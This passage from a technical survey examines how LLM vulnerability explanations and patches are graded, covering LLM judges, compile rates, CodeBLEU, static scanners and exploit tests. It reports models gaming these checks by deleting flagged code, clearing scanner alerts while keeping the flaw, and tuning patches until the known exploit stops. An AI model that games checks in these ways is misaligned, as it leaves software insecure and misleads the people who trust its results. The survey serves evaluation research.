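In Lira and colleagues' study, the practitioner who graded the explanations had the documented vulnerability type, the affected lines and a description of the patch, much the same information that the LLM judges received. The practitioner could therefore check each explanation against a reference instead of judging only how convincing it sounded.

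Partial credit also makes little difference. Only 21 of the 986 explanations got a 1 for correctness, and if the practitioner had given those 21 a zero, 94% of the explanations would still have been rated fully correct.

The choice of sample matters more. Lira and colleagues say the graded explanations were for detected vulnerabilities, which would exclude the misses. The results fit this description. When GPT-4.1 Mini saw only the function, it missed 24% of the vulnerable functions, but just 6.8% of its sampled explanations from that setting got a zero for correctness. An explanation of why vulnerable code is safe can hardly deserve full marks, so either the sample contained relatively few misses or the grading was generous. VADER's graders, by contrast, scored every response, so a model that overlooked the flaw also lost the points for explanation.

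Excluding missed vulnerabilities can't explain the gap with DREA, because Sun and Meng also graded only correct flags. The programming language can't explain it either, since Haiku 4.5 averaged 1.98 on Lira and colleagues' Python functions. Stronger models also can't explain it, because GPT-4.1 Mini got full marks for correctness on 91% of its explanations, while the later and more capable GPT-5.2 accurately explained only 68% to 74% of its correct flags.

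That leaves the particular vulnerabilities and the strictness of the grading. Lira and colleagues warn that the models may have seen some of their CVEs in training, which would make the flaws easier to explain. Their written standard for a 2 is about as demanding as the standards given to the LLM judges, but one person applied it to nearly a thousand explanations without a second grader, so we can't tell how consistently it was applied. Until someone grades the same explanations both ways, the 1.94 is weak evidence that models rarely reach the right verdict by luck.

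### Can a cheaper check replace the judge?

Comparing CWE types is much simpler than comparing root causes. Li and colleagues compared types for 400 answers from Qwen3-4B, a small open model. They accepted an answer if it named the documented type or a close relative in the CWE hierarchy. For a use-after-free flaw (CWE-416), in which a program uses memory it has already released, they would also accept CWE-825, the broader type directly above it.

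Qwen3-4B correctly flagged 138 vulnerabilities but named an acceptable type for only 16 of them. Nine of those 16 explanations were about something unrelated to the documented flaw, while about eight explanations whose type was counted as wrong identified the right root cause. Matching by type would therefore have accepted nine bad explanations and rejected about eight of the roughly 15 good ones.

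### How far LLM judges agree with people

Sun and Meng had two security researchers grade 50 of the explanations that GPT-4.1 had judged. GPT-4.1 agreed with one researcher on 96% of them and with the other on 94%. The researchers agreed with each other on 92%.

Raw agreement can look high by chance, so studies also report Cohen's kappa, which is

κ = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>),

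where *p*<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected by chance. If two graders each accept half of the explanations, they will agree on about 50% by luck, so 96% agreement gives a kappa of (0.96 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.92. This is the value that Sun and Meng report. The sample is small, though. With two disagreements in 50, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be as low as 86%.

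Lu and colleagues checked 200 explanations that GPT-5 had labeled matches and 200 that it had labeled mismatches. The human graders overturned 1.5% of the matches and 9% of the mismatches, so GPT-5 more often erred by rejecting a good explanation. If the same error rates hold for the 2,394 correct verdicts, GPT-5 mislabeled about 65 of the 725 mismatches and about 25 of the matches. Correcting these errors would lower the share of correct verdicts with a wrong reason only slightly, from 30.3% to about 28.6%.

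Other judges are less reliable. Li and colleagues tested three on 400 of Qwen3-4B's answers about vulnerable code and checked the judgements by hand. GPT-4.1 mini wrongly accepted 59 answers, GPT-OSS-20B made 5 errors and GPT-OSS-120B made 1. Most of GPT-4.1 mini's errors were on answers that named the right or a similar type of vulnerability but explained it wrongly, which the judge was supposed to catch.

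An error rate of 59 in 400, or about 15%, is too high when good explanations are as rare as they are from this model. If these 400 answers included about 15 good ones, as in the comparison of CWE types, GPT-4.1 mini would have accepted at most 74 answers, about 80% of them wrong. The model under test would have appeared roughly five times as good as it was. False alarms outnumber real findings for the same reason when vulnerabilities are rare.

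The near-perfect result for GPT-OSS-120B also needs some caution. In the comparison of CWE types, Qwen3-4B called the code safe in nearly two thirds of its answers, and a judge can reject those without following any argument about a root cause. A harder test would use explanations from a stronger model, with most of the details right and one wrong step.

All these checks measure whether a judge applies a standard as people do, but researchers still have to choose the standard. *Towards Explainable Vulnerability Detection with Large Language Models* (2024), which also found LLM grades close to manual ones, notes that the field has no definitive standard for a correct or complete explanation. It grades accuracy, clarity and actionability (whether the explanation offers practical advice on fixing the flaw). An explanation that confidently blames the wrong line could score well on clarity, so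 averaging the three grades would hide the error that matters most here.

### What a correct explanation leaves open

An explanation can match the documented flaw without being the reason for the verdict. Li and colleagues deliberately produced such explanations by giving the model DeepSeek-R1 the CVE description and the fix, then telling it to write an analysis that appeared to come from the code alone. The analyses led to the right verdicts because the model already had the answers.

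When Li and colleagues trained a smaller model on these analyses, it learned to mention CVE numbers and vulnerability types unrelated to the code it was given. A model trained instead on analyses that DeepSeek-R1 had written without seeing the answers, and that a judge had approved, got about three times as many pairs right. Under test, a model could do something similar without being told to, for instance by recognising a published CVE and then describing it, and a grader who reads only the explanation can't detect this.

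Tests on altered code give some indirect evidence that models' explanations don't rest only on the logic of the flaw. Lu and colleagues took 100 small programs from Juliet, a standard collection of test programs with known flaws. They renamed variables, inserted code that never runs and made other changes that don't affect what a program does, while leaving the lines responsible for the flaw as they were. These changes should make little difference to explanations based only on the flaw's logic, but average reasoning F1 across the ten models fell from 53% to 27% under the basic prompt, and from 62% to 48% when the prompt named the weakness type.

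Ullah and colleagues had found something similar in 2023. Renaming functions or variables, or adding library functions, caused GPT-4 to answer wrongly in 17% of cases. Such tests show that irrelevant features of the code influence the answer, but not what produced any particular verdict. The Juliet programs are also much simpler than real software.

A correct explanation of the cause doesn't guarantee a working patch either, because the patch has to remove that cause without breaking anything else. A model could correctly explain the invented function's overflow and then write patch E, which rejects legitimate 64-byte messages.

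In VADER, Liu and colleagues report a correlation above 0.97 between the scores for patches and those for classification and test plans. A model that picks the wrong flaw will usually do badly on all three, which could account for much of the correlation. The correlation doesn't show how often a model that has understood the flaw repairs it correctly.

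## Compiling, text similarity and static scanners as measures of repair

The most direct test of a patch is to run the patched program and attack it. This requires a program that builds and a working exploit, but most known vulnerabilities come without a ready-made exploit. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *PATCHEVAL*, collected 1,000 CVEs in Go, JavaScript and Python code and tried to give each one a working exploit test. They found public exploits for 442 but got only 192 of these running within a limit of two hours each. For the other 558, they tried to write an exploit from scratch under the same limit and succeeded with 38. That left 770 without a test. Some of the largest datasets, including Big-Vul, have no tests.

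Studies that use such data therefore grade patches without running them. They check whether the patch compiles, how closely it resembles the developers' fix, or whether a static scanner (a tool that searches code for known dangerous patterns) still reports a problem.

### Compile rate and pass@1

The compile rate is the share of generated patches that a compiler accepts. Some papers report the same number as pass@1. In general, pass@*k* estimates the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If *c* of *n* attempts succeeded,

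pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. For *k* = 1 this reduces to *c*/*n*. Pass@1 was designed for tasks with tests, where success means passing them. When a dataset has no tests and success means compiling, pass@1 is just the compile rate, so a reader has to check which kind of success a paper counted.

Datasets like Big-Vul also store single functions, which rarely compile alone because they use types and helper functions defined elsewhere in the project. In *Metrics Failure in LLM-Based Code Vulnerability Repair*, Nepal, Aryal and colleagues (2026) work around this with a harness that reads the compiler's errors about missing names, adds a made-up declaration for each name and tries again, up to six times. The compiler only checks the code, without producing a program, so a patch can count as compiling here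 and still fail to build in the real project.

### Exact match and CodeBLEU

Exact match counts a patch as correct only if it is identical to the developers' fix. The survey *SoK* (2025) uses "consistency rate" for the share of vulnerabilities for which a tool produces at least one patch identical to the developers' fix. Its "success rate" also accepts patches that are written differently but have the same meaning. Researchers also use close matches to look for memorised fixes.

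CodeBLEU gives partial credit for resemblance. *CodeBLEU* (2020) defines it as a weighted sum of four comparisons with a reference solution:

CodeBLEU = α · BLEU + β · BLEU<sub>weight</sub> + γ · Match<sub>ast</sub> + δ · Match<sub>df</sub>

CodeBLEU compares a candidate fix with a reference fix and has four parts. The first, BLEU, comes from machine translation and measures how many short runs of symbols the two texts share. The second does the same but gives some symbols, such as the language's keywords, more weight. The third turns each piece of code into a syntax tree, which shows how its expressions and statements nest, and counts the share of the reference's subtrees that also occur in the candidate. The fourth looks at which variables in the reference get their values from which others, and counts the share of these links that the candidate reproduces. *Out of the BLEU* (2022) gives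 the last two parts a weight of 0.4 each.

A bad patch can score high on all four parts. Patch E for the invented function differs from patch D only in using `>=` instead of `>`, so CodeBLEU would give E an almost perfect score, even though E drops legitimate messages.

### Five experiments on the compile rate

Nepal and colleagues tested how well these scores measure repair. They took 203 vulnerable functions from Big-Vul, 29 for each of seven weakness types, and asked three open models, CodeGen-350M and two sizes of DeepSeek-Coder, to fix them. Each model made five attempts per function under each of three prompts, for 3,045 patches per model.

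| Output | Compile rate | Compile rate under 1989 C rules | CodeBLEU | diff_F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-350M | 5.45% | 10.25% | 0.463 | 0.281 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 3.45% | 8.83% | 0.662 | 0.235 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 3.32% | 8.90% | 0.675 | 0.211 |
| Unchanged vulnerable function | not reported | not reported | 0.775 | 0 |

(The last column is explained below.)

Most of the compile failures came from the test setup. Nepal and colleagues sorted the failures by main cause and attributed about 64% to something other than the model. That share varied by less than one percentage point between models. The biggest cause, at about 44%, was missing project context that the invented declarations could not replace. Another 15% to 19% came from Big-Vul, whose processing had stripped the return type (a word such as `void` at the start of a C function) from some of its functions. The models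 copied the damaged first line, and the compiler rejected it. Malformed code from the model accounted for 18% to 19% of failures.

The 1989 version of C allows a function to omit its return type. Nepal and colleagues rechecked the same patches with a compiler flag that selects the older rules, and the compile rate rose by a factor of 1.8 to 2.7, depending on the model and on whether they used all the functions or a subset of 70. Every patch that had compiled before still compiled. Two papers could therefore report very different compile rates for identical patches, and readers could not tell why unless both stated their compiler settings.

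The flag's effect also helps to interpret the 64%. The flag raised each model's compile rate by about 5 percentage points, but missing return types were the main cause of failure for 14% to 18% of all patches. Most of those patches must still have failed with the flag, either because the harness treated them as C++, which the flag doesn't affect, or because they had other errors. A perfect setup would therefore probably not have turned all of the "not the model" failures into successes.

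In another experiment, the models could write up to 512 tokens (word fragments) instead of 256. On the subset of 70 functions, the share of patches cut off midway fell from 33–48% to 16–18%, while the compile rate rose by at most 1.3 percentage points. Nepal and colleagues conclude that the compile rate barely responds to real improvement. This conclusion is a little harsh because the rates were so low to begin with. For DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, the rise from 4.0% to 5.3% meant that about a third more patches compiled.

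Compile rate and CodeBLEU ranked the three models in opposite orders, though the differences in compile rate were within the margin of error. Neither ranking shows which model repairs best. The last row of the table is stronger evidence against CodeBLEU, because submitting the vulnerable function unchanged scored 0.775, higher than any model. A typical fix changes only a few lines, so the unchanged function already contains most of the developers' version. A model that attempts a repair and also rewrites some harmless lines loses points it would have kept by returning the function unchanged.

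The last experiment made compiling an explicit goal. When a patch by DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B failed to compile, the harness sent the compiler's error back to the model and asked for another attempt, for three rounds in all. The compile rate for the version of the model trained to follow instructions rose from 3.9% (about 8 of the 203 functions) to 9.4% (about 19). But in some of the patches that now compiled, the model had simply removed the code that caused the errors. One output replaced the whole function with an empty data structure and the comment "your fields here".

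Nepal and colleagues found 14 such non-repairs across two versions of the model, 12 of them from the instruction-trained version. If all 12 were among that version's final 19 successes, most of those successes were not repairs. The counts are small, and the search may have missed some cases because it used keywords and length to select candidates for manual reading.

### Scoring only the edited lines

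Nepal and colleagues also tried a score called diff_F1 that ignores the unchanged part of the function. It compares the lines that the model added with those that the developers added, and does the same for removed lines:

diff_F1 = (1/|*S*|) Σ<sub>*s*∈*S*</sub> F1(*s*<sub>h</sub>, *s*<sub>m</sub>)

*S* contains "added", "removed" or both, depending on what the developers did. For each, *s*<sub>h</sub> is the set of lines the developers added or removed, and *s*<sub>m</sub> is the model's set. F1 is twice the number of symbols the two sets share, divided by the total number of symbols in both. A patch that changes nothing scores 0, and one that makes exactly the developers' edit scores 1.

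Suppose the developers had fixed the invented function by adding the single line `if (n > 64) return;`, which has eight symbols. Other one-line patches would then score as follows:

| Line added | Correct repair? | diff_F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None (patch A) | No | 0 |
| `if (n == 300) return;` (patch C) | No | 0.71 |
| `if (n > sizeof(buf)) return;` | Yes | 0.74 |
| `if (n >= 64) return;` (patch E) | No | 0.94 |

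The correct patch in the third row does the same thing as the developers' line, because `sizeof(buf)` is 64. It still scores well below patch E and barely above patch C, which blocks only one attack. Exact match would reject it along with the others.

The score also gives some credit for deletion. If the developers removed a few lines, a patch that deletes most of the function removes those lines too. The 14 non-repairs from the feedback experiment scored between 0.08 and 0.48. When Nepal and colleagues replaced the body of each of the 203 functions with a single line that returned zero, the average score was 0.22, about the same as the models' averages of 0.21 to 0.28.

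CodeGen's first place on diff_F1 is not evidence of better repairs either. It returned the function unchanged in 7% of its patches, compared with 26% and 27% for the two DeepSeek models. Without these patches, the three models score 0.28 to 0.31, and CodeGen no longer leads. Nepal and colleagues recommend diff_F1 only as a quick way to screen out patches that change nothing or, in some cases, delete everything. They have not compared diff_F1 with human ratings or run any exploits against the patches.

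### Which findings depend on the models

The three models have at most 6.7 billion parameters, date from 2024 or earlier, and produced few patches that compiled. Models are now far stronger, so these compile rates are a poor guide to how well current models perform.

The score of 0.775 for an unchanged function doesn't depend on any model, and neither do the missing return types in Big-Vul. Nepal and colleagues argue that the compiler flag's effect doesn't depend on the model either, since they tested the same patches under both settings. Their test shows that the flag can change a compile rate, but the size of the change depends on the patches. A model that restored the missing return type, for example, would gain nothing from the older rules.

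The 64% figure is less certain. It hardly varied between the three models, but all of them were weak, and a stronger model might work around some of the missing context. An agent that can build the whole project would avoid much of this problem. Stronger models might also score higher on CodeBLEU than the unchanged copy, or respond to compiler errors with real corrections.

### Comparing these scores with tests

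Han, Kwak and colleagues (2026) had working tests for comparison in *Rethinking the Capability of Fine-Tuned Language Models for Automated Vulnerability Repair*. Their benchmark, L-AVRBench, has 70 C and C++ vulnerabilities, each with an exploit and the project's own tests. They generated 2,520 patches with each of three models that other researchers had trained specifically for repair, all small by current standards.

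| Model | Compiled | Passed functionality tests | Blocked the exploit | Passed both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VulRepair | 232 | 145 | 74 | 19 |
| VulMaster | 410 | 288 | 137 | 88 |
| VulAdvisor | 788 | 684 | 51 | 24 |

Ranking VulAdvisor and VulMaster by compile rate would put the wrong model first. VulAdvisor's patches compiled almost twice as often as VulMaster's, but only 3% of its compiling patches passed both kinds of test. VulMaster produced more than three times as many patches that passed both.

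Exact match missed nearly all the patches that passed both kinds of test. Only four of the 131 were identical to the developers' fix, and all four repaired the same vulnerability. Han and colleagues read the passing patches and found faults in many, so not all of the other 127 were good repairs. But up to 50 patches had passed in the six cases where they judged a model's best patch reasonable, so exact match probably still missed most of the good ones.

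Often a model can't match the developers' text because its input lacks the names they used. In one case the developers limited a value with the constant `JPC_MAXBANDS`, defined in another file. VulMaster received only the function and wrote the number 128 instead, which Han and colleagues consider a valid repair. In a dataset drawn from Big-Vul and CVEfixes, 70% of the developers' fixes use functions or variables from outside the function being repaired.

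BLEU and CodeBLEU scores overlapped heavily between passing and failing patches, so they did not separate good patches from bad ones. The scores also depend on how researchers average them. VulMaster's developers pooled all its outputs into one text before scoring and reported a CodeBLEU of 40.9. Han and colleagues retrained the model, scored each patch separately and got 58.3, although the exact-match rate was almost the same (20.5% compared with 20.0%).

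### When a static scanner finds nothing

When a scanner is used as a grader, an empty report counts as evidence of a repair. But the report can also be empty because the scanner could not read the code or has no rule for the flaw.

Nepal and colleagues ran the scanner Semgrep on 9,131 of their patches, and it reported no vulnerabilities in any of them, even though the model had returned the vulnerable function unchanged in roughly 1,800. Semgrep matches its rules against the structure of the code, and most of the patches were too broken to parse, so the rules had nothing to match. That can't explain the clean reports for the 372 patches that compiled. Semgrep probably reported nothing for those because its default rules cover few of the seven weakness types. Nepal and colleagues rightly drew no conclusions about repair from these reports.

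An evaluator can catch this problem by scanning the original code first. If the scanner misses the known flaw in that code, a clean scan of the patched version is no evidence that the flaw was fixed. In *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026), Semgrep's free edition found none of the known flaws in four vulnerable WordPress plugins, though it reported 19 other issues.

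The alert also has to concern the right flaw. *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code* (2026) examined nine Semgrep alerts in old C and C++ projects and found that none was related to the documented vulnerability. Seven had still counted as correct detections because the scoring accepted any alert of a qualifying type. A patch could remove such an alert, or leave it in place, without affecting the documented flaw.

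Scanners do better when their rules fit the task. In *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (2026), the scanner CodeQL used 41 rules, 12 of them written for the test scenarios. It agreed with manual inspection on 37 of 40 AI-written programs, but two of the 20 programs it found no vulnerability in were vulnerable.

Scanners did much worse in *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (2026). Human reviewers judged 61% of the AI-written samples secure, and Semgrep rated 60% secure. But Semgrep agreed with the reviewers on only 65% of the individual samples, and CodeQL on 61%. A tool that called every sample secure would also have agreed on 61%. Surveys that rely on scanners to judge AI-written code are open to the same errors on individual samples.

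### When an alert disappears

A scanner's alert can disappear while the flaw it correctly flagged remains. In *Preserve the Vulnerability, Break the Alert*, Cao, Ding and Xu (2026) started with 172 cases in which CodeQL had correctly traced untrusted data to a dangerous operation in a real JavaScript package. They gave a language model the alert and asked it to rewrite one function in a natural-looking way that kept the vulnerability. With three attempts per case, the model made the alert disappear in 26.2% of cases, usually because CodeQL has an incomplete description of how some library functions pass data along and so stopped tracing the data.

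When Cao and colleagues asked the same model only to tidy up the code, without showing it the alert, no alerts disappeared, so ordinary rewriting is unlikely to clear an alert by accident. The 26.2% is not an estimate of how often genuine attempts at repair fail this way, because the model had instructions to keep the flaw. The risk is greater when a model or developer keeps trying until the alert clears, since any change that clears it is then accepted, even if the flaw remains. According to Cao and colleagues, GitHub counts a fix suggested by its Copilot Autofix tool as successful if the alert is gone, no new alert appears and the project's tests pass. Those tests usually check features, so they may not trigger the flaw.

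### Looking secure by removing code

The simplest way to pass a scanner is to delete the code it flags. *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation* (Dai, Xu and Tao, 2025) found this in four methods meant to make models write safer code. The models wrote new programs instead of patches, but the scoring problem is the same. Most earlier studies measured security with CodeQL on one set of tasks and functionality on another, which doesn't show whether the secure programs work. Two earlier benchmarks, CodeGuard+ and CWEval, measured both on the same programs, but they had only 91 and 119 tasks.

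Dai and colleagues ran three scanners and functional tests on the same programs. With DeepSeek-Coder, they looked at tasks where the original model had written a working program that at least one scanner flagged. In 14% to 47% of these tasks, depending on the method, the new program raised no alerts but no longer worked. They read these broken programs and found that the method had removed the code related to the vulnerability in 60% to 92% of them. One program kept only the import lines and the function's name and parameters.

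The choice of scanner also affected the scores. For one model and method, CodeQL rated 99% of the programs secure, Bandit 75% and Bearer 65%. CodeQL's score was highest because it missed the most flaws. Dai and colleagues checked a sample by hand and found 21 vulnerable programs, of which CodeQL caught two, Bandit three and Bearer nine. Bearer also raised six false alarms, compared with two for Bandit and none for CodeQL.

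*How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (2026) likewise found that scanners were especially likely to rate non-working programs as secure. Between 37% and 60% of the outputs in its tests did not work. For PromSec, the method that most often removed code in Dai and colleagues' sample, CodeQL rated 98.5% of the outputs secure, but only 15.5% both worked and passed all the security checks.

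## Running the functional tests and the known exploit

When a vulnerability comes with a working exploit and a program that builds, an evaluator can attack the patched program instead of comparing texts or trusting a scanner. Most studies that do this follow some version of the same procedure:

1. Run the exploit and the regression tests on the unpatched program. The exploit should succeed, and any test that already fails can't count against the patch.
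2. Apply the patch to the source code.
3. Build the program.
4. Run the exploit again. It should now fail.
5. Run the regression tests again. Those that passed before should still pass.

Steps 2 and 3 remove malformed patches and patches that don't compile. All five patches for the invented function pass both steps. Patch A, which changes nothing, then fails the exploit run, and patch B, which deletes the function's body, fails the regression tests. C, D and E pass every step, although C blocks only the known attack and E rejects a legitimate message.

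An exploit can be written as an ordinary software test. *Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities* (Garg and Degiovanni, 2025) describes such tests in Vul4J, a collection of Java vulnerabilities. Each exploit test must fail on the vulnerable version, for instance because the program throws an error or times out, and pass on the version with the developers' fix. A test that gives the same result on both versions can't be used to grade other fixes.

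*The History Is the Detector* (2026) adds a run in which the evaluator removes the patch and checks that the exploit works again. This guards against crediting the patch when the exploit stopped working for an unrelated reason, such as a server that went down between the first two runs. All 23 patches in the paper's small trial passed. Patch C would also pass, because removing it makes the exploit work again.

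An agent that can read the exploit test may tailor its patch to that test. *CVE-Bench*, a set of 20 Python vulnerabilities, therefore hides its security test until the agent has finished, then runs it along with the project's regression tests. Web applications written in PHP rarely have test suites, so *SlicePatch*, a system for repairing them, instead uses differential fuzzing, which compares how two versions of a program respond to generated inputs.

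### 319 patches for 64 Java vulnerabilities

In *Why LLMs Fail*, Al-Maamari (2026) ran the exploit and the full test suite on patches by one Google model. Al-Maamari calls it Gemini 2.0 Flash in the introduction and Gemini 3.0 Flash when describing the experiment. The model received the vulnerable code and the name of the weakness type, without tools or feedback. It wrote five patches for each of 64 Vul4J vulnerabilities, and one timeout left 319 to grade. The developers' fixes all compiled and passed in the same environment, so a broken test setup probably didn't cause many of the failures.

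| Outcome | Patches | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit blocked, functional tests pass | 79 | 24.8% |
| Exploit works, functional tests pass | 33 | 10.3% |
| Exploit blocked, functional tests fail | 1 | 0.3% |
| Exploit works, functional tests fail | 164 | 51.4% |
| Does not compile | 42 | 13.2% |

The second row shows that 33 of the 112 patches that passed every functional test (29%) left the program open to the known attack. A project that relied only on its ordinary test suite would have accepted those 33 patches.

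The 51.4% in the fourth row makes the patches look worse than they are. One failing test is enough to put a patch there, and most of these patches failed only a small share of the tests. Al-Maamari also reports the share of tests that each patch passed, relative to the developers' fix, and for three quarters of all 319 patches it was at least 96.8%. By subtraction, roughly 125 of the 164 patches in the fourth row must have reached that level. Some may not have broken any feature. Vul4J's exploit tests are themselves unit tests, often taken from the project. If the full suite included some of them, a patch that left the flaw open but broke nothing else would have failed both the exploit test and the functional tests. The 33 patches in the second row show that this can't have happened every time.

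Results varied a lot between types of weakness. Al-Maamari gives fix rates for the six types with at least 20 patches:

| Weakness type | Vulnerabilities | Patches | Compiled | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite loop (CWE-835) | 8 | 40 | 100% | 45% |
| XML external entities (CWE-611) | 5 | 25 | 80% | 40% |
| Path traversal (CWE-22) | 5 | 25 | 72% | 20% |
| Cross-site scripting (CWE-79) | 6 | 30 | 83% | 17% |
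| Permissions (CWE-264) | 4 | 20 | 100% | 15% |
| Input validation (CWE-20) | 8 | 40 | 95% | 0% |

Al-Maamari argues that a loop needs only a condition that ends it, whereas validating input requires knowing what the particular application should accept. This is plausible, but each rate is based on four to eight vulnerabilities, and five attempts at the same flaw tend to succeed or fail together. The zero rate for input validation is also not a general limit, since several of the older models that Garg and Degiovanni tested fixed CVE-2018-1000531, an input-validation flaw from the same collection. However, their patches only had to compile and pass the exploit tests.

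Permissions flaws produced the most deceptive patches. Seven of the 20 passed all the functional tests and remained exploitable.

### Grading by the exploit alone

Some benchmarks leave out the functional tests. *VulnRepairEval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) counts a repair as successful if the original exploit works on the unpatched program and fails on the patched one.

The benchmark has 23 Python vulnerabilities published between 2017 and 2024. The model receives the affected source files but no hint about the flaw, so it has to find the flaw and write a patch as a standard diff, which lists the lines to remove and add.

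Twelve models took the test. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, repaired 5 of the 23 vulnerabilities, and four models repaired none. These are models from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest. Wang and colleagues also sorted the failures of six reasoning models:

| Model | Repaired | Missed the flaw | Found it, but wrote a faulty patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 | 14 | 4 |
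| DeepSeek R1 | 4 | 14 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 16 | 5 |
| Qwen3 235B Thinking | 2 | 13 | 8 |
| o4-mini | 1 | 17 | 5 |
| Qwen3 8B Thinking | 0 | 18 | 5 |

The six models failed 124 times in total, and in 92 of those cases they had missed the flaw, so a low score here reflects poor detection more than poor repair. Format errors also lowered the scores. An OpenAI model correctly located one flaw that let attackers run their own commands, but it left the line numbers out of its patch, so the harness couldn't apply it.

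Prompted directly, DeepSeek V3 declared the code safe or offered no patch in 20 of the 23 cases and repaired the other three. When Wang and colleagues ran it inside SWE-agent, software that lets a model explore and edit a project in several steps, it repaired six, one more than Gemini 2.5 Pro repaired without an agent. But DeepSeek V3 tended to filter the input instead of changing the faulty logic. Such filters stopped the attacks used in the test without always removing the root cause, as patch C does. Wang and colleagues accept that a failed exploit is necessary for a repair but not sufficient.

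Grading by the exploit alone also accepts patches that damage the program. In *CodeMechanic* (2026), a repair tool produced 51 patches that passed an exploit replay. A manual audit found that 17 of them broke intended functionality. Half of the other 34 were equivalent to the developers' fix.

### PatchEval: adding functional tests to the exploit

For the 230 PATCHEVAL vulnerabilities that have exploit tests, Wei and colleagues also chose unit tests that run the code near the fix. Each vulnerability has its own isolated container, so every patch runs under the same conditions.

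Four researchers stripped unrelated changes from each developer's fix, keeping only the lines that remove the vulnerability. Eight senior experts then reviewed the 1,000 results and had 103 revised.

In the main experiment, ten models and three agents each made one attempt per vulnerability. They received the vulnerable function, a description of the flaw and an example of a similar repair. The table gives five of the 13 results:

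| System | Exploit blocked | Exploit blocked and unit tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61 | 53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58 | 52 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53 | 41 |
| GPT-4.1 | 51 | 43 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 47 | 44 |

The best system repaired 53 of 230, or 23.0%. Across all 13 systems, about one in eight of the patches that blocked the exploit failed a unit test. These failures changed the ranking. DeepSeek-V3 blocked more exploits than DeepSeek-R1 but produced fewer patches that also passed the unit tests.

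One of the rejected patches was for CVE-2022-46146, a flaw in a login system used with the monitoring software Prometheus. The server cached the result of each password check under a key made by joining the username, the stored password hash (a scrambled form of the correct password) and the password the user typed. Nothing separated the three parts, so an attacker could choose a username and password that produced a misleading key and got past the check. The developers' fix puts a colon between the parts, among other changes.

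The model's patch left the typed password out of the key. This stopped the exploit but also broke normal authentication, creating a new vulnerability that the security test missed and a functional unit test caught. The unit test logs in as alice with the right password, then tries a wrong one, which the server must refuse. With the model's patch, both attempts have the same key, so the server can reuse the first result for the second. Anyone who knew alice's username could then probably log in as her after she had logged in herself.

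The scores also depended heavily on the information the systems received. SWE-agent's total fell from 53 to 32 when it wasn't given the vulnerable function, and GPT-4.1's fell from 43 to 22 without the description and the example repair. The systems also did better on smaller fixes. On average, they repaired about a third of the vulnerabilities whose reference patch changed at most five lines, but fewer than a tenth of those whose patch changed more than 20.

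Feedback made the largest difference. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could see compiler errors and failed exploit tests and try again, its total rose from 52 to 122 after five rounds and to 134 after ten. This casts doubt on Al-Maamari's conclusion that refining a failed patch is unlikely to help. Al-Maamari did not try a second round and based that conclusion on how few patches came close to passing everything.

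However, the higher totals are weaker evidence that each patch fixes the flaw. The feedback came from the same checks that decided the score, so a model could keep adjusting its patch until the known exploit stopped working. Patch C could have been produced this way. Wei and colleagues reviewed the tests to make sure they reached the vulnerable code, but they acknowledge that a patch can pass them all and still leave the flaw in place.

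### Logical vulnerabilities

For the invented function, the sanitizer determines what counts as a failure. No correct C program writes past the end of a buffer, so one tool can catch that mistake in any project. A logical vulnerability instead breaks a rule specific to the program, such as who may read a file or which steps must come before a payment. The program can run normally throughout the attack, so a sanitizer may report nothing.

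In *LogicEval*, Rashid, Al Ishtiaq and colleagues (2026) collected 122 such vulnerabilities to test repair tools. One of their examples is CVE-2019-1543 in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. The encryption method ChaCha20-Poly1305 needs a nonce, a value that must be different for every message encrypted with the same key. The standard requires a 12-byte nonce, but OpenSSL accepted up to 16 bytes, used the last 12 and silently dropped the rest. Two 16-byte nonces that differed only in their first four bytes therefore became the same nonce, which can expose the encrypted messages to attack.

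OpenSSL doesn't crash when it accepts a nonce that is too long, and a test that encrypts and then decrypts a message will pass. The developers' fix lowers the maximum nonce length from 16 bytes to 12. To check a model's patch, someone who knows the rule has to write a test that supplies a longer nonce and expects OpenSSL to refuse it. *INTENTFIX*, another study of logical flaws, also notes that such flaws pass traditional testing.

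An earlier version of LogicEval, with 43 real vulnerabilities and 43 synthetic Java ones, reports results for Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and o3-mini. Rashid and colleagues told the models which lines to change and tried many prompts. They compiled each patch, ran the tests where a project had suitable ones, and read every patch that passed. The models produced a correct patch for only 5 of the 43 real vulnerabilities.

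When the prompt didn't describe the flaw, the models often treated the code as if it had a memory error and repaired that instead. These patches compiled more often than those written with a description for Llama (61% compared with 44%) and Qwen (72% compared with 53%), but they did not address the real flaw. The three models are now old, so the 5 in 43 is a poor guide to what current models can do. The test is still difficult to write, because that difficulty depends on the program's rules and not on the model.

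### From 34% to 97%

*SEC-bench* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is limited to flaws that a sanitizer can detect. It contains 200 vulnerabilities in C and C++ projects. The agent receives a description of the flaw, the sequence of function calls that led to the crash, the project's code and a working exploit. Its patch succeeds if it applies, compiles and stops the sanitizer from reporting the vulnerability when the same exploit runs again. The success criteria include no regression tests, so patches B, C and E would all count as repairs.

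The best success rate in 2025 was 34.0%, by Claude 3.7 Sonnet using the agent software OpenHands. Many attempts failed before the exploit ran. In tests on 80 of the vulnerabilities, 62% of OpenHands' failures were patches in an incorrect format, often because the agent had changed far too much. In one case it modified about 7,000 lines, while two other agents changed fewer than ten. Success rates also varied by chance. When Lee and colleagues ran o3-mini through SWE-agent five times, its success rate averaged 30.0% with a standard deviation of 7.9%, so a small gap between two agents is weak evidence that one is better.

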